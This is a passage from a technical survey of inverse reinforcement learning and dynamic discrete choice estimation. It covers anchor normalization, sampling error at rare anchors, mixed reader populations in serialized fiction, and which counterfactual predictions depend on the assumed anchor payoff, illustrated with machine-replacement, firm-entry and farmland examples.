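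Rust's method gets a full mark too, although Zeng, Hong and Garcia found that its likelihood is not concave for one group of buses. EconIRL's *Choosing and Comparing Estimators* treats reaching the global maximum as a condition for Rust's method to recover the reward, not as a guarantee. SAmQ counts as scalable, but its code ran out of memory at 2,500 trajectories in the bus experiments.

The semi-gradient method gets no mark for satisfying the Bellman equation or for global optimality. Kang and colleagues wanted to estimate a whole reward function, while Adusumilli and Eckardt wanted only a few reward parameters. In their own simulation, with 1,000 buses over 30 periods, the mileage coefficient averaged −0.1492, against a true value of −0.15. EconIRL obtained −0.1468 with nearly the same spread between samples. The marks are missing because there is no general proof, and they are little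 guide to accuracy when the linear form is right.

### Attempts to replicate GLADIUS

EconIRL's developers also repeated the standard bus experiment with two simulated datasets for each sample size. The release page lists no author, so it is unclear how independent they are of Kang and colleagues.

| Trajectories | Rust's method, published | Rust's method, EconIRL | GLADIUS, published | GLADIUS, EconIRL |
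|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.44 | 7.0 |
| 250 | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 4.2 |

EconIRL's results for Rust's method roughly match the published ones, which suggests that it reproduced the design correctly. For GLADIUS, EconIRL's error is twice the published figure with 50 trajectories and five times with 250. For 250 trajectories, the sampling calculation above gives an expected contribution to the error of about 2 per cent from mileage 1 alone, which is more than the whole published error but less than EconIRL's.

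EconIRL found that GLADIUS learned how the cost of keeping rises with mileage but had trouble estimating the level of that cost. At mileage 1, the true reward for keeping is −1, the difference between a Q-value of −52.5 and a discounted next value of −51.5. If one network's output is off by half a per cent, the reward is off by about a quarter. The corrected loss as Kang and colleagues wrote it did not get the level right, plausibly because an error of e in the level adds only (1−β)²e² to the loss. EconIRL's default version therefore computes a fitted target for the anchor's Q-value, as in fitted Q-iteration.

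Another test, with a linear reward, known anchor payoffs and 21 states, had a similar outcome. Each state was encoded in 64 features, according to EconIRL's *High-State Example*. EconIRL's *Simulation Study* reports that the raw estimates of rewards and values failed their accuracy checks, but the policy, the Q-function and a version of the reward projected onto analyst-supplied features were reasonably accurate. Policies computed for changed conditions also performed nearly as well as the best possible ones, but EconIRL warns that this does not validate the reward.

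EconIRL therefore advises analysts to interpret only the projected differences between actions' payoffs, and only with a credible anchor. It does not consider its bus results a successful replication of GLADIUS's published error, but the results do not refute that error either, because they come from two datasets per sample size and a modified loss.

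## Checking the data: rare anchors and mixed populations

In the simulated bus records, the anchor action was common and every manager had the same preferences. Real records often lack both features, and a model's close fit to the observed choices may not reveal the problem.

### Sampling error at the anchor

Suppose the agent visits a state n times and takes the anchor with probability p on each visit. The share of anchor choices has variance p(1−p)/n, and the slope of log p is 1/p, so the standard error of the estimated log probability is about

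√((1−p)/(np)).

For p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 0.31. When the anchor is rare, the formula is close to one over the square root of the number of anchor choices, about ten here, so the other 990 visits add almost no precision.

Let e(s) be the error in the estimated log π(a₀|s), and D(s) the error it causes in the soft value V(s). With exact transition probabilities, the anchor value equation gives

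D(s) = −e(s) + β E[D(s') | s,a₀].

If e is 0.31 in every state and β is 0.9, every value is too low by 0.31/0.1 = 3.1. The reward of another action a contains V(s) − β E[V(s') | s,a], so nine tenths of that error cancels and the reward is too low by only 0.31. (The error in log π(a|s) itself is negligible if the agent takes a often.)

An error with the same size and sign everywhere could come from a classifier that predicts the anchor too often in all states. Sampling errors in a table of counts are different, because each state has its own sample. The general formula for the error in the reward of a is

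−e(s) + β { E[D(s') | s,a₀] − E[D(s') | s,a] }.

The term in braces compares the value errors in the states the anchor leads to with those in the states a leads to. It is zero if D is the same in every state. Suppose instead that the anchor leaves the state unchanged, as staying out of a market may do, and that e is 0.31 in state A and −0.31 in state B. The same error then recurs in every future period, so V is 3.1 too low in A and 3.1 too high in B. The estimated reward for an action that moves the agent from A to B is therefore too low by 3.1 + 0.9 × 3.1 = 5.89.

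The error in the reward therefore depends on where the anchor leads. The table shows this error for an action that leads to a different state, with β = 0.9. The last column gives its standard deviation when each state's e is drawn independently with a standard deviation of 0.31.

| Where the anchor leads | Reward error if e = 0.31 everywhere | Typical reward error if e varies independently |
|---|---|---|
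| Back to the same state | 0.31 | 4.2 |
| To one restart state | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| To a final state of known value | 0.03 | 0.42 |

An anchor that restarts the process leads to the same next state from every state, so differences between states last only one period. An anchor that ends the process is even better, because if its payoff and the final state's value are both zero, V(s) equals −log π(a₀|s) and errors do not accumulate.

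When an anchor action is rare, the data also contain little evidence about which state follows it. If it leads to either of two states with equal probability, an estimate of that probability from ten records has a standard error of 0.16.

### Clipping and more frequent anchors

If the agent never takes the anchor in some state, counting gives it an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Programs usually avoid this by clipping, which replaces every probability below a floor with the floor. Floors of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.000001 make −log π(a₀|s) equal to 4.6, 6.9 and 13.8. If the anchor ends the process with a payoff of zero, −log π(a₀|s) is the estimated value of the state, so the choice of floor determines that estimate.

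If p were above 0.003, 1,000 visits would include at least one anchor choice at least 95 per cent of the time. Seeing none therefore suggests that −log p is at least 5.8. A floor of 0.01 on p is inconsistent with the data, because an action with that probability would go unchosen in only about 4 of 100,000 samples of this size. For such a state, an analyst can justify a lower bound on −log p but not a point estimate.

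A neural network fills the same gap by using data from similar states. This is also an assumption, but the analyst can partly test it by grouping the states where the network predicts a low anchor probability and comparing the predicted number of anchor choices with the actual number in records kept out of training.

A more frequent anchor reduces the noise. With p = 0.2 and 1,000 visits, the standard error is 0.06, and an anchor with p = 0.01 would need almost 25,000 visits per state to match it. The choices still provide little information about the rare action, but the noise now affects mainly that action's own reward, where it enters once instead of accumulating through V.

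However, the analyst must know the new anchor's payoff, and the payoffs of frequent actions, such as keeping a bus engine, are often unknown. Switching to a frequent action and guessing its payoff replaces noise with bias, which more data will not reduce.

### Two groups in one record

Suppose a serial has 2,000 readers and its chapters are all equally good. Half the readers are loyal and leave with probability 0.1 at each chapter, and the other half are casual and leave with probability 0.5. Leaving is permanent and has a payoff of zero, and β is 0.9. The reward formula then gives a constant payoff per chapter of 0.12 for loyal readers and −0.62 for casual readers.

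The pooled record looks different, because casual readers leave sooner and the mix of remaining readers changes.

| Chapter | Loyal readers left | Casual readers left | Share who leave | Payoff of reading, one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% | −0.43 |
| 2 | 900 | 500 | 24% | −0.34 |
| 3 | 810 | 250 | 19% | −0.24 |
| 4 | 729 | 125 | 16% | −0.13 |

No single reader with a stable reward could produce these percentages, because the chapters are alike and such a reader would leave at the same rate every time. An analyst who pooled the data from all chapters until everyone had left would find an average exit rate of 17 per cent and a payoff of about zero, figures that describe neither group.

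Adding the chapter number to the state restores a perfect fit, because every set of choice probabilities has some reward that fits it. The fitted reward, shown in the last column of the table, rises with every chapter, so the analyst would conclude that the story improves or that readers become hooked.

This mistake matters if the platform sells the first three chapters as a bundle, so every reader reaches chapter 4. The one-agent model predicts that 16 per cent will leave there, but 30 per cent will, because the casual readers are still present and no more attached to the story than before.

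If each person reads only one serial, an analyst cannot tell a mixed population from an improving story. Data on a second serial can separate the two if tastes persist. Of the readers who left the first serial at chapter 1, five in six are casual, so 43 per cent of this group would leave the next serial at its first chapter. Among those who read at least three chapters, 16 per cent would. If all readers were identical, the figure would be 30 per cent in both groups. An analyst can run the same test on other data by adding each person's earlier choices to the classifier. If those choices improve predictions for people kept out of training, either the population is mixed or the state omits something that persists.

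Differences in behaviour alone are weak evidence of different tastes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* (Halperin, 2017) uses simulated consumer demand to show that noise among identical customers is easy to mistake for heterogeneity. If all 2,000 readers left with probability 0.3 at each chapter, about 600 would leave at the first chapter and about 336 would still be reading after five. Sorting them by how long they stayed would produce one group that looked loyal and another that looked casual.

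Ignoring real heterogeneity can seriously distort estimates, though. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) estimates household demand for cola with and without unobserved consumer types. Leaving out the types understates the response of a product's sales to its own price by up to about 85 per cent, and the compensation households would need to be as well off after a soda tax as before by up to about 90 per cent. Both figures are relative to the model with types, since nobody knows the households' true preferences.

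### Lee, Sudhir and Wang's latent segments

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026), the serialized fiction study mentioned in the first section, combines AIRL with an anchor. It also allows for unobserved groups of readers, which it calls segments. Each reader stays in the same segment throughout, but the record does not show which one.

Each segment k has its own policy π_k and AIRL score, g_k(s,a) + β h_k(s') − h_k(s), which equals log π_k(a|s) after successful training.

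To make the reward g_k unique, the researchers set g_k(s,exit) to zero in every state and h_k to zero in the final state that readers enter when they leave. For leaving, this means log π_k(exit|s) = −h_k(s), so h_k is the segment's soft value. The reward of reading follows:

g_k(s,read) = log π_k(read|s) + h_k(s) − β h_k(s').

This is the earlier anchor calculation for an action that ends the process. The two zeros do not remove AIRL's difficulty with random transitions.

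The documentation page econirl's *AIRL-Het* sets out the estimation as a loop:

1. Start with a share λ_k and a policy for each segment.
2. Calculate the probability that each reader belongs to segment k, which is proportional to λ_k times the product of π_k(a|s) over that reader's choices.
3. Run AIRL separately for each segment, weighting every reader's records by that probability and keeping the two zeros fixed.
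4. Set each share to the average membership probability, and repeat until the fit stops changing.

In the two-group example, with equal starting shares and the right policies, a reader who finishes three chapters is loyal with probability 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.85, and one who leaves immediately is loyal with probability 0.17. Many readers with short histories are therefore hard to classify, and separating segments with similar policies takes much more data.

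econirl's version works with a finite list of states and takes the transition probabilities as an input. Lee, Sudhir and Wang use neural networks to estimate rewards from the text of the chapters, according to Rawat and Rust, and train on observed transitions. econirl reports no standard errors because the adversarial step does not maximize a likelihood.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang apply their model to 15 months of reading and payment records from a fiction platform. Two segments account for most of the reading and nearly all purchases. "Pay & Read" customers tend to buy access, while "Wait & Read" customers tend to wait until a chapter becomes free. In the researchers' simulations, free access can lead a reader to buy more later, and longer delays can shift reading towards paid chapters. Prices that depend on a chapter's content raise revenue while preserving total use. Rawat and Rust explain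 that free access helps readers who are willing to pay get through weaker episodes, so the platform earns more by charging for the most engaging ones.

These results are predictions from the estimated rewards. They assume that leaving a serial is worth the same to both segments, although a heavy user may have other serials to read. They also depend on exits, which each reader makes at most once per serial, and dividing readers into segments leaves fewer exits for each estimate. If ten exits in a state split evenly between two equally large segments, the standard error of the log probability rises from 0.31 to about 0.45.

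### Checks, in order

The simplest check is to count how often the agent takes the anchor in each state, or in groups of similar states, and to repeat the count for each estimated segment. The standard-error formula converts these counts into standard errors for log π(a₀|s), and the anchor value equation propagates them to the rewards. This shows which rewards depend on a few observed choices, a clipping floor or a network's extrapolation. The analyst should include the states that the anchor leads to, since their values also enter the calculation. Even if the agent takes the anchor often, the payoff assumed for it may be wrong, and this check would not reveal that.

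The next step is to repeat the estimation with different random seeds and, where possible, different anchors. If the rewards change from seed to seed by more than the differences the analyst wants to interpret, the optimizer is not reaching a consistent solution. Segment labels are arbitrary, so the analyst must match segments across runs before comparing them. Agreement between seeds is weak reassurance because every run uses the same data and clipping floor, so changing the floor is a better test.

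Two anchors should give the same rewards, up to sampling error, if both payoffs are known. A larger disagreement means a payoff, the discount factor, the shock distribution, or an estimated policy or transition probability is wrong. If the analyst knows only one payoff and sets the other to zero for convenience, the rewards should differ. Both sets of rewards should still reproduce the same choice probabilities under the original transitions, and a failure to do so points to an error in the computation.

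Simulated data can then show whether the method would work if its assumptions were true. The analyst picks a reward, simulates a dataset with the same size, discount factor and anchor frequency as the real one, and runs the whole procedure on it. Simulating two groups with different rewards and fitting a single reward to both shows what a mixed population would look like in the output. These simulations cannot show that real people behave as the model assumes.

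econirl tested its version of the segment method in this way, with two segments, 61 states and the choice to read, wait or leave. It assigned 89.5 per cent of trajectories to the right segment, and no segment's estimated policy was far from the true one. But the largest loss from using the estimated rewards to choose a policy was 0.119 after a change in transition probabilities, against 0.015 after a change in rewards and 0.007 after the removal of an action. Accurate choice probabilities had not guaranteed equally good predictions for changed transitions. The test says nothing about the actual fiction platform, whose records are proprietary, as econirl's *Serialized-Content Example* points out.

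The most demanding check uses records from after the environment changed. The analyst estimates the rewards from the earlier records alone, predicts behaviour under the new conditions, and compares this with what people did. *Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) describes such a test for a model of how people take online courses. The paper simulates the effect of releasing lectures all at once, then tests the predictions on data from after the course platform Coursera switched from sequential to simultaneous release.

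Serialized fiction offers a similar opportunity. In *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, Lee, Vineet Kumar and Sudhir study a US platform that shortened the wait for free chapters by different amounts across 10,000 series with over a million users. They compare matched series before and after the change, but don't use estimated rewards to predict its effects. Shorter waits increased reading substantially. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, while drastic ones could replace paid reading with free reading, although loyal readers of some series still paid more. A reward model estimated on records from before the change would have to predict these varied effects on revenue, which is much harder than predicting that people read more when they wait less.

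Such a test can expose a wrong anchor payoff that every earlier check missed, as long as the predictions for that change depend on the payoff. But a prediction can also fail because the discount factor is wrong, because readers do not yet understand the new rules, or because the shorter waits attracted new readers with different tastes. Following the same readers before and after the change rules out the last explanation.

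## Which predictions depend on the anchor

Every anchor payoff fits the observed choices equally well, but some counterfactuals, meaning predictions of behaviour under changed conditions, depend on which payoff the analyst assumed. Kang calls the anchor a normalization because it rules out no pattern of choices, and the earlier calculations support this. The economists Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki, and separately Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, published results in 2014 showing that counterfactuals can depend on the anchor. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) extended these results to almost any change in an agent's circumstances.

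### The machine with a wrong anchor

The owner of the Good-or-Worn machine replaces 20 per cent of Good machines and 50 per cent of Worn ones, and β is 0.9. Suppose the analyst sets both replacement payoffs to zero. This is correct for Good machines, but replacing a Worn one really pays −1 because the owner has to pay for its disposal. With the true payoffs, the anchor value equation still gives V(Good) = 16.094, but V(Worn) is 14.178 instead of 15.178. The true rewards for keeping a machine are 2.249 for Good and 0.725 for Worn, while the analyst found 1.799 and 0.825. The true rewards differ from the analyst's by shaping, with Φ(Good) = 0 and Φ(Worn) = −1.

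The table gives the replacement rates that each reward predicts, first for Good machines and then for Worn ones. The right-hand column uses the rewards from the sum-to-zero rule.

| Change | True reward | Replacement set to zero | Payoffs sum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% |
| Subsidy of 1 for every replacement | 37.0%, 67.0% | 37.0%, 67.0% | 37.0%, 67.0% |
| Good machines stop wearing out | 9.5%, 73.3% | 14.2%, 62.4% | 18.0%, 54.1% |
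| Replacement payoffs halved | 18.0%, 56.1% | 20%, 50% | 27.3%, 53.0% |

All three rewards lead to the same prediction for the subsidy, but to different predictions when Good machines stop wearing out. A Good machine is worth 1.916 more than a Worn one under the true reward, but only 0.916 more under the zero anchor. The owner kept most Good machines despite risking the larger loss, so the immediate payoff of keeping one must be higher than the zero anchor implies. When the risk disappears, the owner therefore has less reason to replace a Good machine than an analyst using the zero anchor would think.

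Halving the replacement payoffs cuts the cost of replacing a Worn machine from 1 to 0.5. The owner then replaces Worn machines more often, and Good ones slightly less often because ending up with a Worn machine is now less bad. The zero anchor predicts no change because it sets the replacement payoffs to zero. The sum-to-zero rule sets the cost of replacing a Good machine at 0.758, so it wrongly predicts that the owner will replace Good machines more often.

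### The condition for a safe prediction

As an earlier section showed, a wrong anchor payoff leaves a shaping term in the estimated rewards, whose potential Φ(s) is the discounted sum of the errors in the anchor payoff for an agent who takes the anchor action forever. When the environment changes, the predicted choices are right exactly when the error in the new rewards is still a shaping term under the new transition probabilities and discount factor, because two rewards predict the same choices only if they differ by shaping.

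If the change adds fixed amounts to the payoffs, the errors and the transitions stay the same, so the same Φ still works. The amounts can differ between states and actions, as long as the analyst can state them before estimating the rewards. They must also be in units of the shock scale, which can make the prediction depend on the normalization again. Rust's conversion from dollars uses the estimated RC, so predicting the effect of a $500 subsidy in his model requires the correct level of RC.

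If the transition probabilities change, the errors are usually no longer shaping terms, because they contain the expected Φ under the old probabilities. Changing the discount factor causes the same problem.

Changing payoffs by a percentage multiplies the errors in them. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor λ does not make the prediction depend on the anchor, because λΦ takes the place of Φ, but using different factors for different actions generally does. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that this applies to the demand curve for new engines that Rust computed by varying the replacement cost. If the cost rises by the same percentage at every mileage, the prediction depends on Rust's assumptions that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that c(0) is zero.

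If the anchor payoff is wrong by the same constant in every state, all estimated rewards shift by that constant. This error does not affect predicted choices when payoffs change by fixed amounts, or when the transitions or discount factor change. It does affect them when one action's payoff changes by a percentage, because the change also scales the error in that payoff, which then no longer equals the error in the others.

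Kalouptsidi and colleagues express the general condition with matrices. Let F_a hold the transition probabilities under action a, and let J be the anchor. If the errors in the anchor's payoffs form a vector u, the errors in the payoffs of action a are A_a u, where

A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹.

Suppose the change multiplies the payoff vector of action a by a matrix H_a and that of the anchor by H_J. The predicted choices are then independent of the anchor exactly when

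H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J for every other action a,

where Ã_a is the same matrix computed with the new transitions and discount factor. The condition contains no rewards. An analyst can therefore check it with estimated transition probabilities alone, before choosing an anchor.

The researchers apply the condition to the kinds of change that economists study in practice:

| Change | Example | Does predicted behaviour depend on the anchor? |
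|---|---|---|
| Add fixed amounts to payoffs | A tuition subsidy | No |
| Multiply every payoff by one number | – | No |
| Remove an action | No doctor visits in the first days of an illness | No, if the other actions' transitions stay the same |
| Add an action | Insurance for farmers | Yes, unless its payoffs and transitions combine those of existing actions in a particular way |
| Change some payoffs by a percentage | A cut in exporters' entry costs | Yes |
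| Give one group another group's payoffs | Cement plants' entry costs from before a clean-air law | Yes for a single action; no for all actions if both groups have the same transitions |
| Change the transition probabilities | More volatile demand | Usually |

They also prove that, among changes that multiply the payoffs by a matrix and add fixed amounts, only three are safe whatever the transition probabilities are: adding fixed amounts, multiplying every payoff by one number, and shifting every payoff by the same amount.

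In a static model, where actions do not affect the next state or the agent ignores the future, every A_a is the identity matrix, so changes in transitions cannot cause errors. Percentage changes to a single action's payoff still can, because choices reveal only differences between payoffs.

### Market conditions that the agent cannot influence

Many published studies ask how firms respond to more volatile demand or how shoppers respond to lasting price changes. The bottom row of the table would cast doubt on their answers, but most of these studies use a model with more structure. The state has a part that the agent controls, such as whether the firm is already in the market, and a part that it cannot affect, such as demand. Variable profits depend on demand, and the analyst can measure them or estimate them from choices. Only entry costs, scrap values and fixed costs need a normalization,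 and the model assumes these do not vary with demand.

Under that assumption, Φ depends only on the part of the state that the firm controls. More volatile demand does not change the expected Φ after any action, so the error remains a shaping term and does not change the prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that most published predictions of this type do not depend on the normalization, if the model is otherwise correct.

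The assumption that scrap value does not vary with market conditions is not always plausible. An earlier study by Kalouptsidi used demolition prices to show that the scrap values of ships vary dramatically with conditions in the shipping industry. If an analyst sets scrap value to zero in such an industry, the resulting error changes with the market, which makes predictions about market volatility unreliable.

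### Gains and losses

Policy makers often want to know how much better off an agent would be, as well as what it would do. For a fixed subsidy, the predicted gain doesn't depend on the anchor either, because a wrong anchor shifts each state's soft value by the same Φ before and after the change. In the machine example, the subsidy of 1 raises the soft value by 3.84 for a Good machine and 4.17 for a Worn one under all three rewards.

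A reward that predicts choices correctly can still give the wrong gain in value. If every payoff doubles, all three rewards still predict the same choices, but the shift in soft value changes from Φ to 2Φ. The zero anchor therefore overstates the gain to the owner of a Worn machine by 1.

### Comparing policies without an anchor

Some questions about the reward itself need no anchor. One is how much more reward one fixed policy would earn than another in the original environment. As the first section showed, shaping changes the total discounted reward only by the Φ of the starting state. This change is the same for every policy that starts there, so it doesn't affect the difference between two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies with log π as the reward, which requires only the choice and transition probabilities.

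For a machine that starts Worn, the discounted rewards of two simple policies, leaving out the shocks, are:

| Reward used | Always keep | Always replace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 7.247 | −1 | 8.247 |
| Replacement set to zero | 8.247 | 0 | 8.247 |
| log π | −6.931 | −15.178 | 8.247 |

The difference between policy values under log π is correct, although the individual values are not meaningful. Van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals for policy values under log π, and an analyst can apply the same method to a difference.

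The difference in value between two policies is independent of the anchor only if both are evaluated under the original transitions and discount factor. If Good machines stopped wearing out, for example, always keeping a Good machine would be worth 22.5 more than always replacing it under the true reward, 18.0 more under the zero anchor and 13.9 more under log π.

### Firms that enter and leave a market

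Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm to show how large the errors can be. Each period, the firm decides whether to operate in a market where demand is high, medium or low, and β is 0.95. The firm pays 9 to enter, has a fixed cost of 5.5 in each later period of operation, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. The analyst knows variable profits but must restrict one of the other three amounts. The researchers try two common choices, setting either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

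| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Profit at high demand, after fixed cost | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Entry at low demand, original conditions | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| … with an entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| … with entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| … with every demand level equally likely next period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
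| … with the entry cost of a cheaper market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

The odd estimates are shaped versions of the true payoffs. Ignoring a fixed cost of 5.5 makes being in the market look better by 5.5 in every period, or 5.5/0.05 = 110 in total. The scrap value must then rise by 110 to reproduce the same exits, and the entry cost must rise by 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 to reproduce the same entry. Ignoring the fixed cost therefore has the same effect as fixing the payoff of being inactive at 120 for a firm that leaves, although it doesn't explicitly specify an anchor action. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that any restrictions just sufficient to determine the rewards are equivalent to fixing the payoffs of a reference action in this way.

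In the true model, a subsidy of 0.9 and a 10 per cent cut in the entry cost are the same policy. The model with no scrap value has a negative entry cost, so a 10 per cent cut makes entry less attractive and the predicted effect has the wrong sign. In the model with no fixed cost, the same cut lowers the entry cost by 11.35. The firm then appears to enter and leave repeatedly to collect the subsidy, and its chance of staying in the market at medium demand falls from 81 to 0.4 per cent, whereas in the true model it falls to 70 per cent. For a firm outside the market at low demand, the policy is worth 5.5 in the true model, −0.3 in the model with no scrap value and 89.8 in the model with no fixed cost.

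Neither restriction affects the prediction for the change in demand in the next-to-last row, because neither creates an error that varies with demand. In the bottom row, the firm's entry cost falls to 6, the level in another market. The true saving is 3, but the estimate is 1.1 in the model without scrap values and 50.5 in the model without fixed costs, because the error in the estimated entry cost differs between markets.

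Aguirregabiria and Suzuki earlier studied a similar firm with scrap value set to zero. According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, that study changed the transitions of the state the firm controls, and its restricted model also predicted responses in the wrong direction.

### American farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues test an anchor on real data, using Paul Scott's (2013) model of whether field owners plant crops. In the model, planting costs may depend on how long ago the field was last in crops. Scott set the payoff of not planting to zero, apart from measured returns such as those from other uses of the land. The researchers compare this anchor with an estimate based on farmland sale prices.

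They treat the resale price as a measure of the value of owning the field. As the reward formula in the first section shows, an analyst who knows V, the choice probabilities and the transitions can calculate every reward without an anchor. The average payoffs per acre, excluding measured returns, are:

| Action and history of the field | "No crops" set to zero | Using resale prices |
|---|---|---|
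| Plant, in crops last year | −$722 | −$1,229 |
| Plant, one year out of crops | −$2,584 | −$1,119 |
| Plant, two or more years out | −$5,071 | −$4,530 |
| Don't plant, in crops last year | 0 | −$2,380 |
| Don't plant, one year out of crops | 0 | $470 |
| Don't plant, two or more years out | 0 | −$455 |

The resale data reject the hypothesis that the three payoffs of not planting are all zero. The anchor also changes the estimated cost of planting. When the payoff of "no crops" is set to zero, planting after a year's break costs over three times as much as planting again immediately, but with resale prices the two cost about the same. The estimates are imprecise, though. For example, the interval for the payoff of taking a field out of crops runs from −$4,050 to −$1,900.

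The two sets of payoffs give the same prediction for a lasting change in crop returns, because returns belong to the measured part of the payoff and both estimates use the same sensitivity to them. The two sets give different predictions, sometimes in opposite directions, for an increase in replanting costs meant to resemble a fertilizer tax. A fixed increase per acre would have given the same prediction under both, so the increase in this exercise must depend on the estimated payoffs.

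Using resale prices replaces the anchor with the assumption that the price equals the owner's value. This holds in a market with many identical buyers, which Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe as the simplest possible setting. One advantage is that an analyst can check parts of this assumption. The researchers found that the fields sold resembled other fields, and that land use did not change when a field was sold.

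### Transferring an anchored reward

Machine-learning researchers face the same issue when they learn a reward from demonstrations in one environment and use it to train a policy for another. Hao and colleagues study this problem with expert demonstrations in the source environment and recorded transitions, but no expert, in the target environment. The environments' transitions, discount factors and shock scales may all differ. As in GenPQR, Hao and colleagues fix the reward with a reference policy ν and a known average payoff g(s), and they say they study the statistical error that arises after this choice.

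The obvious method is modular. The analyst estimates q, the source value function from which GenPQR computes the reward, then treats that reward as known and solves the target problem. Any error Δ(s,a) in q makes the reward wrong by

Δ(s,a) − Σ_b ν(b|s) Δ(s,b),

and this goes straight into the target values.

Their alternative, the coupled method, solves the source and target Bellman equations as one problem. An error Δ leaves the source equation unsatisfied, and Δ can be computed from the size of that discrepancy if the transitions under ν are known. The joint solution in effect uses the discrepancy to correct the target equation, so the error cancels to a first approximation. Errors in the estimated source transitions do not cancel. The main analysis also assumes the expert's choice probabilities are known, though an appendix derives a further correction for estimating them.

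Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 actions, using no treatment as the anchor. The table shows results with 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a target shock scale of 0.05.

| | Modular | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of target Q-values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Squared error of target state values, all states weighted equally | 83.4 | 6.7 |
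| Squared error of the reward | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| Regret of the target policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The coupled method estimates values much more accurately, but its policy's regret, the shortfall from the best achievable value, is only about 2 per cent lower. A third method, which started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction, had similar value errors and the same regret as the coupled method, yet its reward error was 18.6. Hao and colleagues trace that reward error to poor estimates for the no-treatment action, which enter every reward because no treatment is the anchor.

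These measures all assume that the normalized reward is the true reward. If the anchor payoff is wrong, both methods converge to the same wrong target as the data grow. In the machine example, if the payoff of replacement is set to zero and Good machines then stop wearing out, both methods would approach a predicted replacement rate of 14.2 per cent, when the owner's rate would be 9.5 per cent. This is a serious limitation for sepsis, where the payoff of no treatment plausibly depends on how ill the patient is.

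### Using a second environment instead of an anchor

A record of the same agent under different transitions can replace the anchor. Let the subscripts 1 and 2 denote the two environments. The reward formula holds in both, and the reward is the same, so

V₁(s) − β₁ E₁[V₁(s') | s,a] − V₂(s) + β₂ E₂[V₂(s') | s,a] = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s).

The right-hand side is observable. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in 2n unknown soft values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes the soft values but not the choices. The equations therefore determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1, the highest rank possible.

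This is the condition that Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing, stated in terms of rank. They require that only constant functions solve the equations when the right-hand side is zero. Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022) also study what several experts reveal about a shared reward.

The machine satisfies the condition if the analyst sees what happens after Good machines stop wearing out. The owner then replaces 9.5 per cent of them, so keeping a Good machine pays log(0.905/0.095) more than replacing it, or 2.249 using the unrounded probability. In the original environment, this same payoff gap equals 1.386 plus 0.45 times the difference in value between a Good and a Worn machine, so that difference is 1.916. It follows that replacing a Worn machine pays 1 less than replacing a Good one, which gives the analyst the disposal cost without an anchor.

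Worn machines then provide a test. The recovered reward predicts that the owner will replace 73.3 per cent of them in the new environment. If the actual rate is clearly different, the reward changed, the discount factor is wrong, or some other assumption has failed. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 2) + 1 spare equations of this kind, so with two actions there is only one, regardless of the number of states.

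An analyst who already has an anchor can use the second environment to test it, but only if predictions about the change depend on the anchor. The replacement subsidy cannot provide this test because the predicted response is the same under all three rewards, so a model could pass with any anchor payoff. In the equations, the response to a subsidy identifies only the difference between V₂ and V₁ and leaves V₁ undetermined.

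A change can also satisfy the rank condition but be too small to help. Suppose the chance that a kept Good machine wears out falls from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of to zero. The owner would then replace 18.2 per cent of Good machines, while the zero anchor predicts 19.1 per cent. With 1,000 observations of Good machines, the standard error of the replacement rate is 1.2 percentage points, so the data could not reliably distinguish the two rates. If wear stops entirely, the actual rate is 9.5 per cent and the predicted rate is 14.2 per cent, and 1,000 observations are more than enough to tell them apart.

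Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the ratio of the largest singular value of the equations' matrix to the second smallest. They use the second smallest because the smallest is always zero, due to the undetermined constant. A large ratio means small errors in the estimated choice or transition probabilities cause large errors in the reward. Like the matrix condition for counterfactuals, the ratio depends only on transitions and discount factors, so an analyst who can choose where to collect a second record can compare the options before collecting it.
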